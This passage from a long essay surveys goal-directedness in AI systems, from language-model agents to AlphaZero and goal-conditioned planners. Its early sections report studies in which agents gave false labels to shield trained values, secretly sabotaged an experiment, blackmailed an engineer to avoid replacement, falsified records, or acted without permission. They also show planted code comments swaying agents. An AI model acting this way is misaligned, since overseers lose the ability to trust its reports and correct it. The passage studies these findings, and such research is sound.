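Arike and colleagues noticed that their emails caused the most drift from the agent's goal when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, which developers train into models. An email about helping pensioners caused more drift than a blunt demand for profit. An agent may therefore keep less firmly to a goal in its prompt if that goal conflicts with something the model learned to value in training.

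In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly coding agents based on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 keep to the goals they are given. Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks under a rule in its system message. One rule required the agent to pass on user records with personal details included, because other teams needed complete data, while the opposite rule required it to remove those details. Two other pairs of rules set security against convenience and against speed. In some runs, the existing code contained comments against the rule. The researchers did ten runs for each combination, and a program checked after each task whether the new code broke the rule.

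Without the comments, GPT-5 mini followed the rule to keep personal details. With comments in favour of privacy, it broke the rule almost every time. It almost never broke the opposite rule, even with comments in favour of complete data. When the rule favoured speed over security, its violation rate under pressure rose from task to task and reached 100% by the ninth. Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry on privacy and convenience, but it rarely broke the rule that favoured speed. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted mainly in the other direction, away from privacy.

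The comparison assumes that the comments were about equally persuasive in both directions, which is hard to arrange. A warning about a legal breach may be a better reason to break a rule than a tip about saving time. An engineer who found a note from the security team in a file might well stop and ask whether the rule still applied. The agents could likewise have taken the comments as news about what the company wanted, and broken the rule without defying their instructions. Treating comments this way is dangerous because anyone who can edit the code can plant them.

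A later experiment gives better evidence that training can override the task in the prompt. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), language models judged records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the work involved mass surveillance. The judges had to state whether the Claude model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

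The researchers kept the records the same and changed one sentence about how the labels would be used. When told that "non-compliant" labels would help train future models not to behave this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate was 27.8% without that sentence and 16.7% when "compliant" labels were said to have this effect instead. Reversing the consequence lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. Some models still gave false labels when the prompt allowed them to decline.

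The models could evidently recognise a refusal, but they changed what they reported because of the expected effect on future models. This resembles Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change, although the future model might not be the same model as the judge. If either goal behaved like a final goal here, it was the disposition they protected, which came from training, rather than the prompt's instruction to label accurately.

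This result is limited because Lynch and colleagues chose records that involved values Claude models tend to defend, and most models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels. A more precise definition of "non-compliant" also reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but in most of the remaining calls the model returned no valid label, usually because it refused to give one.

The effects of an agent's history and its training are harder to separate in another of their scenarios, where an agent works on a fictional experiment at an AI company. The agent reads old messages in which it objected to the experiment and its project leader overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven, but both told the team. Training may have led the models to oppose the experiment,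 but the scenario also gave them a record of having opposed it. Gemini wrote in 12 runs that the situation might be a test, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

### Less than full effort

An agent can keep the right goal but work on it with less than its full ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness relative to what a model can do:

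GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model scores 1 for goal-directedness if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly. It scores 0 if it does no better than random choice. Suppose random choices would produce a 15-centimetre tower, and full use of the model's abilities would produce a 17-centimetre one. If the model builds a 16-centimetre tower, it scores 0.5.

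The hard part is estimating how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model had to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then used those errors to simulate which blocks it would choose if it measured just as carefully when building a tower.

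None of the eight models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, appeared to use its abilities fully on the block-building task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what it appeared able to build.

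Everitt and colleagues suggest that training models to give short answers and finish promptly could compete with the goal of building a good tower. This would be a milder case of a trained disposition overriding the prompt. Another possibility is that the models were worse at combining skills than at using them one at a time. The researchers think this unlikely, because the models nearly always described the right approach, but a model that can describe an approach may still be unable to carry it out. Their experiments left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own measurements.

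Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an agent got distracted from its goal as well as whether it lacked effort. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, find its way to a goal square on a grid. In some grids, it needed a key to open a door on the way, and it succeeded every time. Other grids had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

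This is a small exception to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's expectation that an agent with a written goal would collect only the keys it needed. The goal text controlled where the agent ended up, but an association between keys and progress affected its route. Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks to read the model's internal states, and recovered a rough map of the grid that included the goal's position. The written goal therefore has a counterpart inside the network. This counterpart is not fixed, since after the model had reasoned about its move, its internal states contained less information about the map and more about the next action.

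### Goals followed too far

In 2025, Anthropic tested models as agents with access to a fictional company's email. The agent learned that an engineer planned to replace it, along with something it could use to blackmail him. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic's researchers stressed that they had deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer other options (Fortune, 2025).

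An agent in this position could be protecting either itself or its goal. Anthropic varied the scenario to separate these motives. In one condition, according to Lawfare, the agent had a mission such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and the company then moved in a conflicting direction. An apparent competitor asked the agent for confidential plans. The agent faced no threat of replacement, so self-preservation would not explain a leak, and the prompted goal would be the more likely motive.

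If the conflict is removed and the company still shares the agent's goal, the agent's replacement can pursue that goal just as well, so the goal gives the agent little reason to resist. Harmful behaviour in this condition would suggest another cause, such as a tendency towards self-preservation that the model learned in training.

When the goal does drive the behaviour, the agent treats an instruction for a job as if it were a final goal. The company that wrote the instruction presumably meant it to apply only while the company wanted the work done, and only by lawful means, but didn't write those conditions down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that reasoned that its primary goal was to serve American interests, that being shut down would prevent this, and that it therefore had to act. Bostrom predicted this instrumental reasoning for an agent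 with a final goal, but here the goal came from a prompt.

Kutasov and colleagues offer a different explanation for Anthropic's own models. They think safety training consisted mostly of conversations and did not cover agents with tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing and continued the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, the goal text matters partly as a cue for what sort of character the model should play. The two explanations are compatible, since a character in such a story would also pursue its mission at any cost.

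The researchers then tried to reduce the behaviour through further training. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

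Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, though Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests cover only some situations. Their experiments still show that training can lead a model to treat the same goal as having limits. After training on the advice conversations, a model with the same mission in its prompt reasoned that the company's leaders had the right to change direction.

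Models can also go wrong by doing what a user asks. In a fictional case from Lynch and colleagues, a startup founder asked an agent to help close his company. The files suggested that he had paid himself money and was hiding it from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records in his favour in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors without permission, even after the founder told it to stop. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should do neither and should refuse instead.

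This variation bears on whether the goal's meaning is independent of what the system has learned. The founder's instructions didn't cover what to do about signs of fraud, so the model had to supply that part from its training, and what it supplied varied.

Tests of goal drift usually leave this problem out, because they count any departure from the prompt as a failure. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which an agent manages an emergency department's queue and is told to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agent receives messages urging it to treat the sickest first. An agent scores perfectly if it keeps a dying patient without insurance waiting behind an insured patient with a sprained ankle. Most of the newer models kept close to their goal for 45 steps, and several recovered from an inherited history better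 than they had in the trading simulation.

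## Value networks in game-playing planners

Unlike a language-model agent, which reads its goal as text, AlphaZero has no written goal. AlphaZero is a program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It looks ahead through possible moves, and a neural network scores the positions it reaches. The program chooses moves that lead to positions with high scores, so the scoring network seems to be the part that holds its goal. One way to test this is to reverse the scores and see whether the program then loses as skilfully as it used to win.

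### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a board position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

The output p gives a probability for each possible move. The value v estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw is 0 and a win is 1.

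AlphaZero doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It uses the network to guide a tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. During training, it ran 800 simulations for each move. A simulation works as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n). Q is the average score of earlier simulations that went through the move, and P is the network's probability for it. N counts the visits to the position and n the visits to the move. The constant c controls how much the program explores.
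2. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it. If the game is over there, the program uses the score under the rules instead.
3. The program passes this score back along the path, updating Q and the visit counts. It reverses the sign at alternate steps, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training games, it instead picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits, which makes the games more varied.

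Silver and colleagues describe the selection rule in words. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the formula, with c set to 1.1, for KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses the same method.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 60 times, choosing move A 50 times and move B 10 times.

| | Q | P | n | Exploration bonus | Total | Total with Q reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
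| Move A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Move B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

A has received most of the visits because the network originally favoured it. But the simulations through B have gone better, so the next one goes to B. If B keeps its lead in Q, it will eventually have more visits than A, and the program will play B.

### What the network learns from

AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns by playing against itself. When a game ends, the program scores the final position by the rules, which gives the result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

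(z − v)² − π·log p + a penalty on large weights

for positions from these games. The squared term is the error in the forecast. If v was 0.2 in a position that the player went on to win, the error is 0.8² = 0.64, and training raises v for similar positions. In the next term, π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and the term is smallest when p matches π. If a search moves its visits from A to B, training makes the network more likely to suggest B, so a later search can start from what this one found.

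For chess, this process took nine hours and 44 million games on several thousand specialised chips. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### Reversing the scores

The last column of the table shows that if someone reverses the sign of Q, move A then has a higher total than move B. The reversed program would not be good at losing, even though reversing the sign looks like changing the utilities in the apples-and-coins system.

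The reason is that v forecasts the results of games in which both sides play to win. If a player has lost a queen for nothing, v is close to −1, because a strong opponent will use the extra queen to force checkmate. A reversed program therefore gives its queen away. This works against an opponent who wants to win, but losing to such an opponent takes no skill.

Losing takes skill when the opponent also wants to lose. In chess problems called selfmates, White must force an unwilling Black to deliver checkmate. White usually needs more pieces than Black, since it takes a lot of power to leave the opponent with only one legal move. A player who wanted to lose against resistance would often want to keep the queen, but the reversed value network scores giving it up more highly.

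The move probabilities are also a problem, because they come from games that both sides tried to win. Suppose a terrible move has a probability of 0.001. In the position above, its exploration bonus before its first visit is only about 0.01, while move A still gets 0.14 after 50 visits. The search may eventually try the terrible move, but it visits most positions deeper in the tree only a few times. In those positions, simulated play mostly follows the network's suggestions, which are attempts to win.

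To build a player that is good at losing, a developer would reverse z, the score for a finished game, and train a new network from scratch. The search procedure and training formula could stay the same. Over millions of games, v would come to predict the results of skilful attempts to lose, and p to suggest moves for losing.

The goal therefore enters AlphaZero through the rules that score a finished game. These rules are used mainly during training, when they determine z, but the search also uses them whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game. If someone reversed the scoring only in a trained program's search, v would still steer the program towards winning positions for most of the game, but the program would avoid delivering checkmate once its simulations reached one.

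A value network's forecast mixes the goal with knowledge. A value of 0.6 depends on what counts as a win, how the pieces move, and how well both players will play from there. In chess, the chance of a win depends on dozens of later moves, and those moves depend on the players' goals, so changing the goal makes the old forecasts wrong. The predictions in the apples-and-coins system didn't depend on the system's goal.

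The rules for scoring a game do well on several of the five tests. They are a separate part of the program, and their meaning doesn't depend on what the network has learned. The developers chose a few of them, such as counting very long chess games as draws. Winning is also the closest thing AlphaZero has to a final goal, though the program, like the apples-and-coins system, can't foresee a change to its goal. But developers can't replace the rules without retraining the network, and for most of a game the rules control play only through the network's forecasts.

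The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong, since one design worked for three very different games. However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. The training procedure is general because it can be used for different goals, but each network it produces is specialized for one goal.

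### MuZero and KataGo

MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, searches without using the rules to simulate moves. Instead, it learns a world model that also predicts rewards, values and move probabilities. The reward predictor learns from the real game, but the search uses only predictions. When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, it gets the exact score from the rules, whereas MuZero's search relies on the network's prediction of how good the outcome is. An error in that prediction therefore changes what the program aims for.

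MuZero has a separate output for reward, which a developer could in principle replace. But the value estimates would still be sums of the old rewards under the old way of playing, so the replacement would have much the same problem as reversing the scores in AlphaZero.

KataGo is easier to redirect. Its network forecasts the final margin in points as well as the winner. Its search can therefore combine a preference for winning with a preference for a large margin, which Wu added to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for games with a handicap. If x is the final margin, the search maximises the expected value of

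u(x) = sign(x) + w·f((x − x₀)/b)

The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, b is the width of the board, w is the weight on the margin, and f is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The program measures the margin relative to x₀, which it sets at the start of every search to the margin it currently expects.

Suppose KataGo predicts that it will win by 20 points on a full-sized 19×19 board. It can play safely and win by exactly 20, or take a risk with a 95% chance of winning by 40 and a 5% chance of losing by 10.

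| Weight on the margin | Safe play | Risky play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only winning counts) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

With a weight of 0.5, which Wu uses to illustrate the formula, the program accepts a small chance of losing to gain 20 extra points, but with a weight of 0.1 it plays safely. The forecasts are the same in every row, so the weight works much like the utilities in the apples-and-coins system.

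Re-centring also affects behaviour. If the program expects to win by 40 points, a further ten are worth about 0.15 at a weight of 0.5. Without re-centring, they would be worth about 0.03, because the curve is nearly flat at large margins, and the program would have little reason to play for them. The program makes this adjustment itself before each move.

Users can also change some of what counts as a win in KataGo. In Go, White moves second and gets extra points as compensation, usually 7.5. If a user raises this to 27.5, Black has to finish 28 points ahead on the board to win, instead of 8. KataGo can adapt because the compensation and certain rules are inputs to the network, and Wu varied them in the training games. According to the program's settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, users can change the rules while it is running.

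The same file has a setting that makes KataGo behave as if it were much stronger or weaker than its opponent. It then plays more safely or more aggressively, depending on who is ahead. The setting also changes the chances of winning that KataGo reports for the same position. A value therefore depends on an assumption about the players as well as on the position.

Users can change KataGo's goal only within the range that its training covered. They can ask for a bigger win or a different version of the rules, but no choice of weight makes KataGo good at losing on purpose, because its forecasts come from games in which both sides tried to win. A large change to the weight could also make those forecasts less accurate. Developers have built other planners that accept a wider range of goals at run time.

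### What researchers found inside the networks

If a value network combines the goal with knowledge, its outputs should change as it learns more about the game, even though the goal stays the same. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for this change in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They saved copies of the chess network during training and tried to reproduce each copy's value output from a few measures familiar to chess players, such as material (which side's pieces are worth more), king safety and how freely the pieces can move.

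Material began to predict the value after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps. When the researchers predicted the value from piece counts alone, the weights settled after about 128,000 steps near the values given in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games between successive copies without seeing these results. He thought the copy at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in handling king safety.

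The rule for scoring a game stayed the same throughout AlphaZero's training. The value network's estimates depended first on pieces and later also on king safety because the program had learned more about what leads to a win. Treating the network as a statement of the program's goal would mistake that learning for a change of goal.

McGrath and colleagues also used positions from 100,000 human games to train probes, which are simple statistical models that predict a given concept from a network's internal states. The probes could recover much of Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position and often detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The network had therefore learned to anticipate at least one move by the opponent before any search.

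The probe's largest errors support this. In 12 positions, it gave White a much better score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The network's internal states apparently already reflected the capture, whereas Stockfish's evaluation leaves captures to a separate search. The network therefore does some looking ahead itself, rather than leaving all of it to the search.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) therefore combined probes with tests of behaviour in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. For each of several patterns taught to beginners, they built 100 positions that the program would win only if it responded correctly when its opponent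 attacked the pattern.

By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help a player connect pieces. The full program, with search, began to pass the tests before the network could pass them alone. Its play also improved before the probes found the patterns in the network. This fits the way AlphaZero learns, because training makes the network imitate the results of the search, so it can later respond immediately with knowledge the program first had to work out move by move. The study didn't test causation directly, for example by removing a pattern from the network and checking whether the program played worse.

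The Hex program did less well with dead cells, empty cells that can't affect the result whoever fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program may not favor useful moves over wasted ones when the result is the same either way. The scoring rule doesn't penalize wasted moves in that case, since a slow win counts as much as a quick one.

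But the probes also found that dead cells were harder to detect in the network than most other patterns, so the program may not have recognised them well. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it failed to recognise a dead cell or recognised it but had no reason to avoid it. The two explanations are connected, because a network that learns only from game results has little pressure to recognise a pattern that rarely affects those results.

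In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) showed that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge. They looked for patterns in the network's internal states that accompanied particular plans in the search, and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games. In one example, most players would capture on the side of the board near the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. Four leading grandmasters studied such examples and then found AlphaZero's moves in new positions more often than before.

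Schut and colleagues assume that each plan has instrumental goals, such as capturing a particular piece. AlphaZero has no list of these goals, and they affect its choices only through the values and probabilities its network gives to positions and moves. A grandmaster who has learned the idea behind the queen move could also use it to decide what to avoid, for example when letting a pupil win. AlphaZero has no comparable way to use what it knows for a different purpose.

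### When the forecast is wrong

A search that relies on learned forecasts also inherits their errors. Silver and colleagues argue that these errors tend to cancel out when the search averages over many positions. If each of 900 forecasts is typically wrong by 0.3, and the errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 0.01. But if the network overrates every position by 0.3 for the same reason, the average is too high by 0.3, and searching more positions like them doesn't reduce the error.

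*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an error of this kind in KataGo. The researchers trained another program to find ways of beating it. In their most effective attack, a group of KataGo's stones forms a ring, which the attacker slowly surrounds. KataGo fails to respond until it is too late to save the stones. The attack could succeed even when KataGo's search used up to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

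KataGo's developers then added positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved versions. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newer attacks. Another retrained attacker, using a larger ring, still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move. The original attack won more often against an undefended KataGo, so the defences probably made attacks harder to find. But human players can easily handle the positions that still defeat the program.

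The attacks are good evidence that the search optimizes for the network's estimate of winning, even where that estimate is wrong, but they don't show which of the network's outputs is at fault. The values may overrate ring-shaped groups, or the move probabilities may direct the search away from the attacker's best moves. Either error would make the other harder to correct.

It is natural to say that KataGo wants to win and has misjudged the position, rather than that it wants to lose its ring of stones. We can make that judgement because the rules of Go determine who won, independently of the network. An observer who had only the network's value estimates could not distinguish a mistake about how to win from a preference for positions with rings in them. This matters for systems outside games, where there may be no rules to check the estimates against.

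### From games to mathematical proofs

The same approach now extends to mathematics. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, which learns to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents the method and describes the system as inspired by AlphaZero.

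AlphaProof's developers automatically translated mathematical problems into about 80 million formal statements for training, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then learned to find proofs for them through reinforcement learning. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, matching a silver medallist's score.

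Lean determines whether a proof is correct, regardless of what the network has learned, in the same way that the rules of chess determine the result of AlphaZero's games. The system can be given a new statement to prove without retraining, much as AlphaZero can start from different chess positions, but its only kind of goal is still to find a proof.

Errors in the network also have a different effect here than in Go. If KataGo overrates a position, it may play into it and lose. An error in AlphaProof's network may lead it to spend its time on a hopeless line of reasoning and fail to find a proof, but Lean won't accept a wrong one. The remaining weak point is the translation from ordinary mathematical language, because the system can correctly prove a formal statement that differs from the question someone meant to ask.

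## Planners whose goal is set at run time

AlphaZero's value network gives a single number for each position, and nobody can separate the goal from the forecast in that number. A network can instead forecast several quantities separately and let a user decide how much each one counts. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) worked out how to do this for agents whose reward changes while their environment stays the same.

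### Separate forecasts for apples and coins

The method describes each step by a list of features, φ, such as the numbers of apples and coins the agent collects. The reward for the step is a weighted sum

r = φ · w

where w contains a weight for each feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The weights stay the same from step to step, so they factor out of the total future reward:

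Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s. The successor features, ψ, give the expected future total of each feature, with later steps counting for less.

Suppose an agent at a fork in a path expects to collect 3 apples and 1 coin if it goes left, and 1 apple and 4 coins if it goes right.

| Weights (apples, coins) | Left, ψ = (3, 1) | Right, ψ = (1, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
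| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | Left |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | Right |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | −1 | Right |

A user can redirect this agent by typing two new weights. It works like the simpler apples-and-coins system, except that it has learned its forecasts, which cover many steps. Barreto and colleagues compare the weights to an animal's preference for water when it is thirsty and food when it is hungry. The agent can also estimate the weights itself from examples of rewards.

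In the last row of the table, where apples have a negative weight, the agent goes right and still expects to pick up an apple there, although it could presumably walk past it. The forecast is based on the agent's behaviour in training, when it was collecting apples. Successor features apply only to a particular policy, much as AlphaZero's forecasts apply to players who are trying to win.

Storing successor features for several policies eases this problem. At each step, the agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the agent has also learned a policy for collecting coins. Under that policy, it expects (0, 6) on the left, where it would walk past a hoard of coins under the apple policy, and (0, 5) on the right. With weights (0, 1), left now scores 6 and right scores 5, so the agent goes left. It would have gone right if it had used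 only the apple policy's forecasts. With weights (−1, 0), both directions score 0 because the agent picks up no apples under the coin policy.

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They proved that if every stored value is accurate to within ε, the combined policy does at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best stored policy from any situation. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, this limit is 2, more than the difference between left and right in the example. In experiments on navigation tasks and a simulated robot arm, the method significantly outperformed the alternatives.

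The guarantee compares the agent only with its own stored policies. If none of them includes climbing trees, no choice of weights will get the agent the apples at the top. The features also limit what a user can ask for, since an agent that counts apples without recording their colour can't prefer red ones. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantee to goals that no weighting of the features expresses exactly, but the agent still chooses using the features it has.

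### A policy for every goal vector

The forward-backward method trains a continuous family of policies, one for each value of a goal vector z, rather than adding policies to a library one goal at a time. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues used it to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025).

The method uses two networks. The backward network, B, turns any state of the body, such as a pose, into a vector. The forward network, F, takes the current state s, an action a and the goal vector z. The dot product of its output and B(s′) estimates how often the body will be in state s′ if it takes that action and then pursues z. The value of the action is F(s, a, z) · z, and the policy for z takes the action with the highest value. Because F takes z as an input, its forecast is for an agent pursuing the new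 goal rather than an old one from training.

A user can set z in three ways, none of which requires further training:

- To specify a reward, the user scores a sample of states, and the program averages B(s) over them, weighted by the scores.
- To specify a pose, the user gives the pose s, and z is simply B(s).
- To specify a movement, the user gives a recording, and z is the average of B over the states in it.

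Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo can compete with methods trained for a single task. In theory, the method can find the best policy for any reward if the vector z is infinitely long and the training data cover every state. In practice, z is finite, so many different rewards produce the same vector and give the policy the same goal. Training on poor data also tends to produce only a few policies, which do badly on useful tasks. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), the method's limitations greatly hinder its use for humanoid robots.

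To prevent this collapse, Tirinzoni and colleagues added recordings of human movement and a further network that judges whether the body moves like the people in them. Training then pushes the policy to maximise

F(s, a, z) · z + αQ(s, a, z)

where this Q is a critic's forecast of how well the movement will match the recordings, and α is a fixed weight. A user sets z but can't change the preference for human-like movement, which training has built into the policy. Someone who asks for a movement that no human would make may therefore get a more human one. Language-model agents combine a replaceable goal with trained dispositions in a similar way.

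The goals are also quite limited in kind. *OMG* (2026) describes Meta Motivo and a related system, BFM-Zero, as working close to the level of individual movements, and adds a separate system that turns language or audio into movements for a robot to follow. A goal vector can direct a body to raise its arms or copy a dance step, but another system would have to decide the reason for the movement.

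### Planning towards a picture

Successor features and goal vectors both rely on forecasts of how the agent will behave later. A planner with a world model does not need such forecasts if it looks only a few steps ahead and considers each sequence of actions explicitly.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a planner of this kind at Meta. They trained an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, on over a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a world model on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The world model predicts how the encoder's numbers will change when the arm moves, rather than predicting every pixel. The robot videos had no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded.

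The user sets a goal by supplying a picture of the desired result. The program then works as follows:

1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal image into numbers.
2. The program samples candidate actions at random, 800 of them in one of the tests, and the world model predicts the result of each.
3. The program scores each candidate by the distance |P(a) − z_g|, where P(a) is the predicted encoding after action a and z_g is the encoding of the goal image. A smaller distance is better.
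4. It samples new candidates near the best ones and repeats this for several rounds, ten in the same test.
5. The arm carries out the first action of the best plan, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

The goal image has no effect on the world model, so changing it leaves the predictions exactly as accurate as before.

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that also takes a goal image but was trained on demonstrations to output actions directly.

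| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did at least as well as Octo on every task, but each figure is based on 20 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. For instance, the planner placed the box more often than it grasped it, even though placing the box includes grasping it.

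The goal images may be part of the reason. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program switched to the second image after four steps and to the third after ten more. People therefore did much of the means-end reasoning that the classical picture assigns to the system. Assran and colleagues explain that longer plans are hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

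Even short plans depended on the setup. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one reaching test, a movement about half as long as the correct one scored best. The robot can still reach its goal because it takes a new image and replans after each action.

### What the encoder leaves out

A planner given a photograph as its goal compares encodings of images, so it can only aim to reduce differences that the encoder has learned to represent, however much detail the photograph shows.

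*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller planner that makes this dependence easier to see. It has 15 million parameters and learns its encoder and world model together from images of simulated tasks. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a similar planner that uses a large pretrained encoder. LeWorldModel succeeded more often than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into place and at moving a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions and worse at the simplest task, finding a way between two rooms.

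If developers trained such a system only to predict its own encodings, the encoder could give every image the same numbers. The predictions would then be perfect, but every situation would be at distance zero from every goal. Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a second training term that keeps the encodings spread out.

A milder version of the problem remains. The researchers trained probes to recover physical facts from the encodings. In the cube task, the probes recovered the cube's position well but had trouble with its orientation in all three systems the researchers compared. The planner may therefore treat a goal as already achieved when the goal image shows the cube in its current position but turned to one side.

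The probe's estimate of which way the robot's gripper was turned had a correlation of 0.92 with the truth when it used DINO-WM's encoder, but only 0.21 with LeWorldModel's. The same picture can therefore set a different goal in each system. An accurate encoding isn't enough for good plans, either. LeWorldModel's encoder represented the agent's position in the two rooms as accurately as a rival encoder did, but the rival led to better plans.

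Goal images also contain irrelevant detail. A photograph of a cup on a shelf shows the position of the robot's arm and everything else in view, without marking the cup as the important part. There is also no obvious way to express "don't spill anything on the way" in a picture. Assran and colleagues hope to connect their world model to a language model so that users can state goals in words, which would add another learned interpretation between the user and the planner.

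### LeCun's proposed architecture

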